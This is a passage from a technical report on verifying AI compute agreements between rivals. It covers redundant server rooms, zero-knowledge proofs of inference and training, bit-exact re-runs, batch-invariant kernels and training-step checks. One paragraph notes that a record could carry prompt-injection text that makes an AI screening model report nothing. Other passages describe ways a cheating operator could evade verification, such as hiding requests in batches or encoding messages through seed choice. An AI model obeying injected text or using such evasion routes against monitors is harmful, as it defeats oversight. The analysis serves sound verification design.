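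Cankaya cites earlier work on redundancy as a defence against attacks. N-Variant Systems runs different versions of one program and withholds the output until they agree, so an attacker needs a single input that defeats every version. SAFER PATH spreads a program across several untrusted processors. Its security depends on the processors being physically different, but the prototype used 30 identical ones on a single FPGA, so it did not test that assumption.

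Making the clusters different is especially hard for AI workloads because each cluster has to reproduce the prover's arithmetic exactly, including its rounding. This limits how differently the clusters' builders can write the software. Using the prover's own code on every cluster would make it easier to get matching results, but would also give all the clusters the same bugs.

The screening software raises a similar problem. Cankaya suggests that an AI model could check the opened records for forbidden uses. But a record might contain text that causes the model to report nothing, an attack known as prompt injection. The same text could work on every cluster if they all use the same model, but clusters with different models may reach different results in borderline cases and block honest verdicts.

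The parties could let any single cluster raise a warning, but the verifier's cluster could then leak secrets through false warnings. It would be safer to start with questions that have exact answers, such as whether a model is on the approved list.

#### Guarding the room

Comparing verdicts does not stop signals that bypass the cables. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the fastest of these channels and recommends power filters and jamming. Jamming adds noise that drowns out a hidden signal.

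Strong protection exists, but the best power filters are made in small numbers, and workers assemble and test them mostly by hand. That is acceptable for one room of three racks, but much less so for hundreds of rooms.

#### Parts that nobody has built

The closest working precedent that Cankaya found is TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases the output only if the results are correct. Its designers built a prototype in 3,543 lines of hardware code. Everyone has to trust that one sentry, whereas Cankaya's design requires several rival machines to produce the same result.

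The complete room is still a proposal. Questions about power and installation remain open, and Cankaya has not settled on a way to feed in the data before the first splitter. The controllers may need custom FPGAs. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network tap to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, but the tap is much simpler than the room.

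Cankaya wants the verification system to be deployable within weeks or months and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Using commercial parts makes those targets more plausible. Attackers still have to test the assembled system before anyone can judge whether it is secure.

### What the room still needs from earlier protections

With several clusters, neither side has to trust an attestation report from the other's chip, which removes the main reason to build the design around a TEE. This is useful because researchers have broken TEEs cheaply. The older tools still help each party defend its own machines.

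| Protection | Role in Cankaya's room |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and signed software | Each owner can protect its own cluster, and the controller rejects programs that both parties have not signed |
| Attestation | An owner can check its own machines, but the other side does not rely on the result |
| TEEs | Optional extra protection against remote intruders |
| Encryption | Protects the prover's stored records, which never leave the building, but the clusters work on readable data |
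| Hashes and signatures | Essential, because they fix each record before the verifier chooses what to check |
| Guards and inspections | Essential, because the comparison cannot detect radio signals or a swapped machine by itself |

A party may find this trade attractive because it can test glass fibres and its own chips more easily than a rival's processor. But it must accept a foreign machine that can read its most valuable data, and rely on the room to contain that machine.

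### Replacing the room with zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for this foreign machine, because the prover would do all the work on its own hardware and the verifier would check only the proof. The network taps would still be needed, because a proof is useful only if it refers to a record the prover can no longer change. The parties would also need to keep looking for undeclared work.

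#### How a proof works

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The verifier can choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether *A* × (*B* × *r*) equals *C* × *r*. This needs far fewer multiplications than computing *A* × *B*, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly fail the test.

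Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the test works only with exact arithmetic. AI chips round as they go, so the two sides can differ slightly even when the prover is honest. Most proof systems therefore use a version of the model that works entirely in whole numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes the main building blocks, which fit together roughly as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole-number model, keeps the intermediate values and commits to them.
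2. Every entry in a matrix multiplication is a long sum. A method called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a million terms take about 20 rounds. In each round the prover answers a random challenge, and a false total is overwhelmingly likely to lead to a contradiction.
3. Some functions are hard to express as sums, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. For these, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct pairs.
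4. The prover opens the commitments at random points, to show that its answers came from the committed values. Random masking keeps the secret values hidden.

The proof takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one small fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, although the prover can process one layer at a time.

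#### What proofs cost in 2026

The 803-second proof mentioned earlier came from zkLLM, a 2024 system. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other.

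| System | Largest model tested | Tokens in one context | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 2.6 on an A100 | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 1,024 | 110 on an H100 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 | 44 on an RTX PRO 6000 | No |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 16,384 | 41 on an RTX PRO 6000 | No |

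The GPUs differ, so the speeds can only be compared roughly. FlashProve needed about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference software. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as its own whole-number version of the model. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the model that FlashProve used, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove the same number of tokens at its average speed.

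Neither of the new systems, FlashProve and Sable, yet meets the needs of an agreement between rivals. FlashProve is for checkers who already have the question and the answer, whereas a treaty verifier should see neither. It also reveals the model's architecture, and Infobae reports that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

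*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that needs far less computation and reveals the values along a random path through the model. Committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference with a 7-billion-parameter model. But each check reveals some of the weights, so it would not suit a prover that wants to keep them secret.

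Whole-number arithmetic is another obstacle. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers compared 192 ordinary replies with the tokens the whole-number model ranked highest, and none matched at every position. An agreement based on these proofs would therefore have to require data centres to serve the whole-number version. The loss of quality may be small, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests, but persuading every operator to change its software could be a bigger problem.

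Bugs are another risk. Developers of some earlier proof systems left out a necessary constraint, which made it possible to prove false statements. FlashProve's developers used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that their protocol is secure, and they also wrote one of its two verifiers in Lean. The Lean verifier is slow, but that matters little when there are few proofs to check, so a treaty verifier could use it.

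#### Does sampling make the cost bearable?

The prover needs to produce proofs only for the records that the verifier picks. Cankaya imagines 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, 100 of those GPUs (0.05%) could prove about 11,000 of the requests. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that the prover had misreported less than 0.028% of requests, a limit that still allows almost 5 million a day.

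At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could make about 9,300 proofs a day and give nearly the same assurance, as long as each request fits within 1,024 tokens.

Larger models will take longer to prove, but Cankaya assumes that a model 100 times larger would take only 10 times as long. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) found a similar pattern in small models, where proving time for the operations it covered rose 8.3-fold as models grew 104-fold, up to 13 billion parameters. Proving time cannot keep growing more slowly than model size indefinitely, because the prover has to run the model to obtain the values it proves. If proving time instead rose in proportion to size, Cankaya's larger example would need 5% of the GPUs instead of 0.5%.

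The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argued that even extremely slow proofs could be useful if data centres proved only a sample of tokens. In the critic's experiments with tiny models, proving a token took over a million times as long as computing it. A data centre that reserved 0.1% of its computing for proofs could check one token in a billion, so a cheat could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before being caught.

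This use of sampling at first seemed as if it might work, but specialists explained that proving one token also requires proving how the model processed every earlier token in the conversation. With an average of 10,000 earlier tokens, each proof takes another 10,000 times as much computation. The data centre could then check only one token in 10 trillion.

Newer systems largely avoid this problem by proving a whole reply at once, so the prover has to process the context only once instead of once per token. If proving a reply takes 50 times as much computing as generating it, a data centre could prove one reply in 50,000 with 0.1% of its computing.

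Very long conversations are still slow to prove, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds to prove the same total number of tokens as one sequence of 16,384. If the same pattern continued, a million-token request would take about nine days on one GPU, and memory might run out first. If the verifier demanded proofs only for short conversations, a cheat could hide violations in long ones, so an agreement could use proofs for short requests and the server room for the rest.

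#### Proofs of training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a different way to verify training, which would prove the rounded arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed. During training, the developer commits to some of the intermediate numbers in every layer. When challenged, it repeats the chosen step on ordinary GPUs. The proof then checks random entries from each table of results, including how the chip rounded them. With 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of a table is about 1 in 10²⁰, but errors that affect less of the table are easier to miss.

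For a 405-billion-parameter model, the paper estimates that proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Checking a single operation would cost about $12. A mixture of small and large checks would cost $326,000 for a $100 million training run. The developer would also spend 2% to 10% more on training, mostly to make the arithmetic repeatable.

These costs are calculated, not measured. The authors expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. They know of no zero-knowledge proof, in the arithmetic that GPUs use, of a full language model's backward pass, the part of training that computes how to change the weights. A proof for even a million-parameter model would be the first, and if they couldn't produce one, they would have to redesign the method. Their plan also leaves out reinforcement learning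 and models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, such as the one used in FlashProve's tests.

If proofs become available years from now, verifiers could demand them for commitments made today. Cankaya notes that a prover who took over the verifier's machines would have to forge results good enough to withstand those later proofs. But the proofs would have to reproduce the original rounding, which FlashProve and Sable do not, and the agreement would have to require provers to keep their records for that long.

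## Making a re-run of inference match exactly

If a re-run is bit-exact, meaning that it reproduces every bit of the original result, a cheating prover can't blame a mismatch on rounding differences, and an honest prover doesn't risk being accused of cheating because of them. Most current inference software allows bit-exact re-runs, as long as the prover records the conditions in which each computation ran.

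### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of leading digits and round off the rest. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the binary digits after the leading 1. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even whole numbers.

Suppose a chip has to add 256, 1 and 1. If it works from left to right, the first step gives 257, which BF16 cannot store. The nearest available numbers, 256 and 258, are equally close, and the standard rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is 0. That is 256. The second 1 then disappears in the same way. If the chip adds the two 1s first, the total is exact:

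(256 + 1) + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 258

The order in which a processor adds many numbers, called the reduction order, can change the result because each addition may be rounded. AI chips usually keep running totals in a 32-bit floating-point format and round to BF16 when they store the result, which makes rounding errors smaller but does not remove them. For example, adding 1 to a 32-bit total of 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged.

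Each layer of a model starts from the rounded results of the layer before, so a difference in one digit can spread. The difference usually has no visible effect until two candidates for the next token have almost the same score. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers asked Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the model to always choose the highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers in total.

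### What changes the reduction order

Batch size is the most common cause of mismatches. A chip works more efficiently if it processes several customers' requests together, as a batch. The number of requests in a batch changes as customers come and go. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects rounding, using the example of a chip with two processors that has to add up a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If there is only one row, the processors share it and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. With the numbers 256, 0, 1 and 1, the first order gives 258 in BF16 and the second gives 256. The total for a customer's row can therefore depend on how many other customers' rows are in the batch.

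The choice of kernel also affects whether a re-run matches exactly. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and choose one based on the size of the tables. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted 18,472 possible configurations of one widely used kernel for attention, the operation in which a model compares a token with earlier ones. Reading the code does not reveal which configurations produce the same outputs. In one of their tests, two configurations of this kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 outputs, while 18 configurations of a different kernel all matched bit for bit.

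Inference software also divides up a single request. It processes the prompt many tokens at a time (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). It may split a long prompt into chunks, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. Xin and colleagues point out that the software groups additions differently when it reads 100 tokens and then writes 50 than when it reads all 150 together.

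Large models need several chips, and two methods of dividing a model among them are common. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds part of every layer and computes part of each sum, and the chips then add their parts together. Changing the number of chips changes how the additions are grouped. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds different layers and passes its finished results to the next chip, so the grouping stays the same.

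The chip's design fixes the order of additions at the lowest level. The multiplication circuits of NVIDIA's A100 add eight products at a time to a running total, and software can't change that. Other chip generations group the products differently. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials, and these approximations can change the last digits even when the additions match.

### Fixed results and random ones

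All these differences are repeatable, so someone who knows the conditions can reproduce the result. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables, each with 2,048 rows and columns, 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result every time. In another test, it multiplied a single row by a table, then multiplied the same row again as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, but repeating the test would give the same two results.

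Atomic addition is different because its order is random. Suppose 100 processors each hold one number to be summed. Each processor adds its number to the total as soon as it is ready. The hardware ensures that every number is included but does not control the order, which depends on details such as memory delays and the chip's temperature. A server could not repeat that order even with a perfect record of the software and batch size.

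Atomic addition is rare in inference and more common in the backward pass of training. During inference, a chip can usually keep all its processors busy by giving them different rows. When several processors have to share a sum, they can combine their parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

An agreement could ban atomic addition of floating-point numbers in monitored inference. Inspectors would need to look for it in the kernels that actually run, because the same model may use it with one software setting but not another.

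### Tests on ordinary software

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether ordinary inference software gives repeatable results without special settings. The tests used unmodified copies of two popular programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented NVIDIA GPUs. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long.

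Cankaya ran the same input repeatedly and compared the numbers the models computed as well as the text they produced. When the hardware model, software, number format and division between chips stayed the same, the results were bit-exact, apart from one exception described below. This held even when the chips were in different companies' data centres. An A100 in a standard slot gave the same results as one mounted on a server module, although a purchaser might regard these as separate products. Small manufacturing differences between chips had no effect.

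Cankaya tested batching by keeping one request the same and changing the number of other requests in the batch. This usually changed the request's results. But batch size had no effect when the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, and some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results when it was generating output. The content of the other requests made no difference in any test.

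The exception involved quantised models, whose weights are compressed to fewer bits. Qwen3 8B gave repeatable results in one compressed integer format, AWQ, but in another, GPTQ, it did so only with the Marlin kernel. With Marlin switched off, vLLM used an older kernel that contained atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. Cankaya traced varying results from Kimi-K2-Thinking to the same step, in which the chip expands compressed weights before using them.

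Software updates can also change results. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for running programs on its GPUs, changed nothing on an A100, but results from version 11.8 differed by 1–5% from those of an early version 12. NVIDIA had revised the selection of kernels between 11.8 and the later version, which the paper gives as 12.0 in one place and 12.1 in another.

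Cankaya compared parts of a small Qwen model with a software imitation of the H100 and found the same pattern of matches whether the GPU's confidential mode was on or off. Running the H100 as a trusted execution environment therefore need not change the rounding.

The tests covered only NVIDIA hardware, and the batch experiments compared fixed batch sizes. On a busy service, the batch size can change with every token. Before relying on this method, the parties should replay logs recorded when a real service is busiest.

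### What the prover must record

Cankaya concludes that a verifier needs five pieces of information to reproduce the numbers.

| Item | Why the server needs it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | Determines the order built into the chip and its approximations | When the operator replaces chips |
| Exact weights, in the number format used | A compressed copy gives different results from the original | When the operator installs a new model |
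| Division of work between chips, for reading and writing separately | Determines how the chips group partial sums | When the operator reorganises the service |
| Software versions and any custom kernels | Determine which kernels are available and when the software selects them | When the operator updates the software |
| Batch size at each pass through the model | Affects the choice of kernel and how it divides the work | Up to once per token |

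Only the batch size changes during normal operation, because it depends on how many customers are waiting. The operator chooses everything else in advance and can record it once. Recording the batch size takes one whole number per pass. If a group of chips ran 50 passes a second and used two bytes for each number, the log would grow by less than 9 megabytes a day.

The log of batch sizes has to be complete, however. A model stores intermediate results for each token in its KV cache and uses them to compute later tokens. If the server uses the wrong batch size for the tenth token, the error can affect every token after it. The server must therefore start at the beginning of the request and use the same sequence of batch sizes as the original run.

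#### When batch size is not enough

A single number can describe a batch only if all its requests are at the same stage. Cankaya notes that some software processes one customer's prompt and generates another's answer in the same pass. The prover must then also record each request's stage and length.

Tests in *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the record also needs to show how the software split each prompt and which stored results it reused. The tests changed one condition at a time on an H200 and counted how often the model's next-token scores stayed bit-exact. The table includes modes of vLLM and another program, SGLang, that are meant to give the same results whatever the batch.

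| Software and model | Different batches | Prompt split differently | Reading compared with writing | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode, Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode, Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode, Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
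| SGLang, deterministic mode, Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

The special mode that worked perfectly for the Llama model failed for Gemma. Qin and colleagues point out that this is not necessarily a bug, since the developers may not have intended it to cover every condition. But the parties still need to test each approved model and cannot rely on the name of a software setting.

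#### Other customers' data

Cankaya's finding that the content of other requests doesn't matter is good for privacy, because the server can re-run one customer's request without the other customers' conversations. In a batch of 64, it can fill the other 63 places with meaningless text of the right length.

This may not work for every model. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Other customers' text can therefore affect how many tokens reach an expert at once, and so how the chip divides the work. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), which examines released kernels, lists expert routing among the mechanisms that can make results depend on the batch. Cankaya got bit-exact results when repeating runs of several such models, but those runs repeated the same batch, so they did not test whether meaningless text could replace the other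 requests.

Xin and colleagues warn that some 8-bit formats calculate one scaling factor from the values in the whole batch, so a large number in one customer's request can directly change the rounding in another's. An agreement could require formats that scale each token separately. Otherwise the prover would have to reveal the whole batch, and the server would process many customers' data to check one request.

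### Which numbers to compare

Comparing output text is a poor test of whether a re-run was exact. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server in *LLM-42*. The two outputs for each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. A prover could therefore misreport the batch size or software version, and the text would often still match.

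Cankaya suggests comparing a hash of the model's internal numbers at the last layer and the last token. These numbers depend on almost everything computed before them, so a small change anywhere is likely to alter them. The prover needs to store and commit to only a short hash for each answer.

The public version of vLLM provides log-probabilities, which show how likely each candidate token was under the model, but not the model's internal numbers. Operators can extract the internal numbers by modifying the software, but Cankaya found that these modifications break easily when the version changes. Hashes of the log-probabilities would be easier to introduce first. Log-probabilities are also sensitive to small changes, and Xin and colleagues used their exact bits to test for differences that left the words unchanged.

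A hash cannot show how close two sets of numbers are, so parties that want to accept differences within a small tolerance need to keep some of the numbers themselves.

#### The shortcut of reading the answer

Gond and colleagues estimate that the faster kind of re-run, which reads a whole recorded answer at once, is typically 10 to 100 times as efficient as generating the answer again token by token. But the tests by Qin and colleagues show that the two methods often produce different numbers.

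For an exact match, either the server must write the answer again at the original pace, or the prover must use software in which reading and writing give the same result. If the recorded tokens were chosen partly at random, the server can write the answer again while hiding the recorded answer from the accelerator only if it can reproduce those random choices.

### Kernels that give the same result in any batch

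The alternative to recording batch sizes is to use batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result for a request no matter how many others the chip processes with it.

Thinking Machines Lab built a set of these kernels by fixing the reduction order in the three operations that add many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. For matrix multiplication, the chip uses one configuration for all batch sizes. For attention, it divides the earlier tokens into pieces of a fixed size. It would split 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even though four pieces of 250 would spread the work more evenly. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

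LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's deterministic mode, which is based on this work. vLLM has a similar mode. Both are somewhat slower because a kernel that works well for one request is rarely the best for a hundred.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a way to achieve batch invariance with less loss of speed. DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels that add numbers in exactly the same order. One handles each request on a single processor, which is efficient when there are many requests. The other spreads a request over several processors when some would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library with its own. The use of these kernels in a leading model shows that batch invariance is practical at large scale.

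#### Correcting the answer afterwards

Gond and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, took another approach with LLM-42. It leaves the fast kernels alone and checks their output:

1. The software reads each prompt separately, so other customers cannot affect it.
2. It writes several dozen candidate tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch is convenient.
3. It processes these tokens again in a group of fixed size. Since most kernels choose their reduction order by the size of the input, the order is now the same every time.
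4. It keeps the tokens that match, plus the next one from the second calculation, and discards the rest.
5. It replaces the stored results from the fast calculation with those from the second and carries on from there.

LLM-42 is designed for services in which only a few requests, such as safety tests, have to be repeatable. It adds little delay when these make up 2% of requests. But under an agreement, the verifier picks which records to check after the prover has answered, so every request has to be repeatable and most of this advantage disappears. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to newer software and found that, with every request repeatable, the typical delay was 3.9 to 5.1 times as long as with their own system.

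LLM-42 could still be useful for recomputation. Its second calculation processes recorded tokens together in a fixed order, so a server could in principle repeat only that calculation and skip the slow stage of generating the tokens. Its developers have not tested this use.

#### Two newer methods

Zhao and colleagues' CoRun also processes each prompt separately, but when generating answers it always uses a batch of the maximum size, filling any empty places with dummy data, so the fast kernels always run on the same shape. Xin and colleagues' Detent identifies which parts of the kernel selection depend on the batch and fixes only those, at values chosen for the expected traffic. Anyone repeating a result needs the same values, so the prover has to add them to its record.

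#### Conflicting figures for the cost

Published figures for how much batch invariance slows inference vary because they measure different things. Cankaya's paper cites a loss of about 20% for Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, but only in matrix multiplication. With these kernels, the reported time for a complete service rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention kernel. Gond and colleagues found that matrix multiplication slowed by 63% for one model's matrices on an H100. They also found that one request that had to be repeatable could cut a server's output by 56%, because SGLang then used the slower kernels for all 11 requests in the batch.

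| System | What the researchers measured | Result compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Time for an 8-billion-parameter model to write 1,000 short answers | 62% longer, with the better attention kernel |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Output of an 8-billion-parameter model, measured by Gond and colleagues | 24–36% lower |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not stated | "Minimal" overhead, and "negligible" for writing answers |
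| LLM-42, all requests repeatable | Output of the same 8-billion-parameter model | Better than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight tests, 6% worse in the other |
| CoRun | Time for one step of writing 32 answers | 32.6 milliseconds instead of 19.4 |
| Detent | Delay per token for models with 30 and 70 billion parameters on four H100s | 4–17% longer |

Detent's results, published in November 2026, make it much easier to ask companies to accept batch invariance. In the same tests, the built-in batch-invariant modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as ordinary software. But Detent is fast only if its settings suit the traffic. One test took more than four times as long with settings meant for a different kind of traffic as with the right ones.

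Detent also does not keep results the same when the number of chips changes. A server that checks a model spread over eight chips would still need eight chips, or software that adds numbers in the same order on fewer.

### Batch invariance hides the batch size

Batch-invariant kernels make a re-run simpler and less resource-intensive. The prover doesn't have to record batch sizes, and the server can re-run one request alone or put challenges from different days in one batch. But the results no longer contain any trace of the original batch size.

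A prover could exploit batch-invariant kernels to hide undeclared requests in a batch of declared ones. Suppose it reports a batch of 16 but actually processes 20, four of them for a forbidden project. A re-run with the declared batch size would still match, because the kernels' results don't depend on batch size. With ordinary kernels, the four extra requests may change the rounding in the other 16, and the re-run would then fail. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on batch size, so that a false report becomes detectable.

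CoRun's padding has a similar weakness. If the batch always has 64 places and only 40 contain declared requests, a cheater could put hidden requests in the other 24 without affecting the declared results.

However, ordinary kernels don't reliably reveal added requests, because some batch sizes produce identical results. A cheat could measure which sizes match and add only as many requests as would go unnoticed. The verifier would still need to account for chip time and outgoing traffic to find hidden work.

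If those other checks are strong, batch invariance is probably the better choice, because it removes the need for a large log and a common cause of mismatches when the prover is honest. If they are weak, the parties have more reason to use ordinary kernels and keep the extra records. They could also require ordinary kernels at first, since Cankaya's method works without changing the prover's software, and switch to batch-invariant kernels after testing them.

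### Repeating random choices

Chatbots usually pick each token at random, weighted by its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely ones. The five-item record covers only the model's numbers, so the prover must also record how the software turned those numbers into words.

Computers normally make such choices with pseudo-random numbers, which look random but are computed from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same seed and method can produce the same numbers. Recording one seed may not be enough on a server with many customers, because if all the requests draw from a shared sequence, the number a request receives depends on its place in the batch. CoRun solves this by giving each request its own sequence, which stays with the request if it moves.

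SGLang's seeded method, which LLM-42 also uses, calculates random noise from the seed with a hash function and adds it to the score of each candidate token. In simplified form, it picks the token with the highest value of:

score ÷ temperature + noise

If a model gives "Queens" a score of 2.0 and "New York" a score of 1.5, "Queens" has the higher score. At a temperature of 1, the software might then add noise of 0.3 to "Queens" and 1.1 to "New York". The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so it picks "New York". A server with the same scores and seed will generate the same noise and make the same choice.

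Even with this method, an answer can depend on other customers' requests. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different way of choosing tokens. The answers did not change when all the requests used ordinary temperature sampling. Detent accepts only seeded temperature sampling, and with that restriction all 512 test answers from each of three models matched bit for bit when re-run in other batches.

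The prover should record the seed, the temperature, any limit on which tokens the software may consider, and the exact version of the sampling code. If the software uses speculative decoding, in which a quicker method drafts tokens for the main model to accept or reject, the prover must record those settings too.

The prover also has to commit to the seed when it produces the answer. If it could choose the seed after a challenge, it could search for one that made the declared model give the recorded answer. This search would be practically impossible for a long answer from a different model, but easy for a one-word reply.

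A prover that commits early can still choose seeds to send hidden messages. It could generate about 1,000 versions of an answer with different seeds and release one whose hash begins with 10 bits of a secret. The answer would look normal, and the re-run would match it. To make this harder, an agreement could set a rule for deriving each seed, for example from the request's serial number and a random value supplied by the verifier. Before using a seed, the server would check that the prover had followed the rule.

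## Re-running training steps

A training run repeats the training step hundreds of thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure how badly it predicted each token. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers to compute the gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how to change that weight. An optimiser then uses the gradient to update the weights. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a server can check a step from the middle of a run only if it has the model as it was just before that step.

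### Checking one stretch at a time

Shavit's 2023 proposal already involved re-running parts of a training run. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying how scientists trained a model, sets out a procedure that would also suit an agreement:

1. The prover divides the run into segments with a fixed number of steps.
2. At the start of each segment, it saves a checkpoint containing the weights, the optimiser's own memory and the state of any random process that alters the data. It also records which batches the segment used and the weights at the end.
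3. It combines the hashes of these records into a single hash, using a structure called a Merkle tree, and publishes the result. It can later show that any one record was included without revealing the others.
4. A random number that did not exist before the commitment decides which segments to check.
5. The verifier's program loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the steps on the recorded batches and compares the final weights with the committed ones.

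Under an agreement, the prover would also commit to the code and software versions. Scher and Thiergart point out that the server, which would then have the full instructions for the run, could check practically any property of it, including the model's design and training data.

A segment that matches when re-run does not prove that the whole training record is genuine. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing", in which a prover joins records from two different training runs and presents them as one. Only the segment containing the join would fail, so a random sample would probably miss it. They suggest running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checking for an abrupt jump in the weights. The end of each segment should also be the start of the next, as in *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for re-running training, so that a prover cannot place a join between two segments.

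The prover could also submit "training" code that copies ready-made weights out of the data, and a re-run would reproduce this perfectly. Baker and colleagues would require the code to have separate functions for the prediction error, the gradient and a simple update rule, and would check the gradient with a second, independently written function. They also recommend verifiably random starting weights and data order, which make it harder to design data that steers the model to a chosen result. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences.

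### Storage and memory for a trillion-parameter model

A checkpoint is much larger than the finished model. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. With 32-bit numbers throughout, a trillion-parameter model needs the following:

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 8 terabytes |
| **Checkpoint** | **12** | **12 terabytes** |
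| Gradient, needed only during a step | 4 | 4 terabytes |

The optimiser Muon keeps one average instead of two, which would reduce the checkpoint to about 8 terabytes. The batch adds very little. The largest version of *DeepSeek-V4* trained on up to 94.4 million tokens per step, which take up less than 400 megabytes at four bytes each.

That model trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it needed at least 350,000 steps. A trillion-parameter model with the same schedule would produce 4.2 million terabytes of checkpoints if the prover saved one at every step, or 42,000 terabytes if it saved one every 100 steps.

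*SciCheck* reduces the storage the prover needs by drawing segments regularly during the run and letting the prover delete the rest. If the run lasted 90 days and the verifier drew segments daily, the prover would hold about 470 terabytes at a time, plus the segments already drawn. However, the verifier could not return to a deleted segment after a whistleblower's tip.

Exact reproducibility offers another way to save storage space. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and published a hash for every step but a checkpoint only every 100 steps. Anyone can check step 150 by re-running training from the checkpoint at step 100 and comparing the hash of the result with the published one. This works only if the re-run is exact, because any difference in the result would change its hash.

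Saving the weights alone takes less space but allows only a weaker check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that 100 copies of a 405-billion-parameter model's 16-bit weights would fill 81 terabytes. A server could repeat the forward and backward passes from these copies, but it could not check the weight update without the optimiser's averages.

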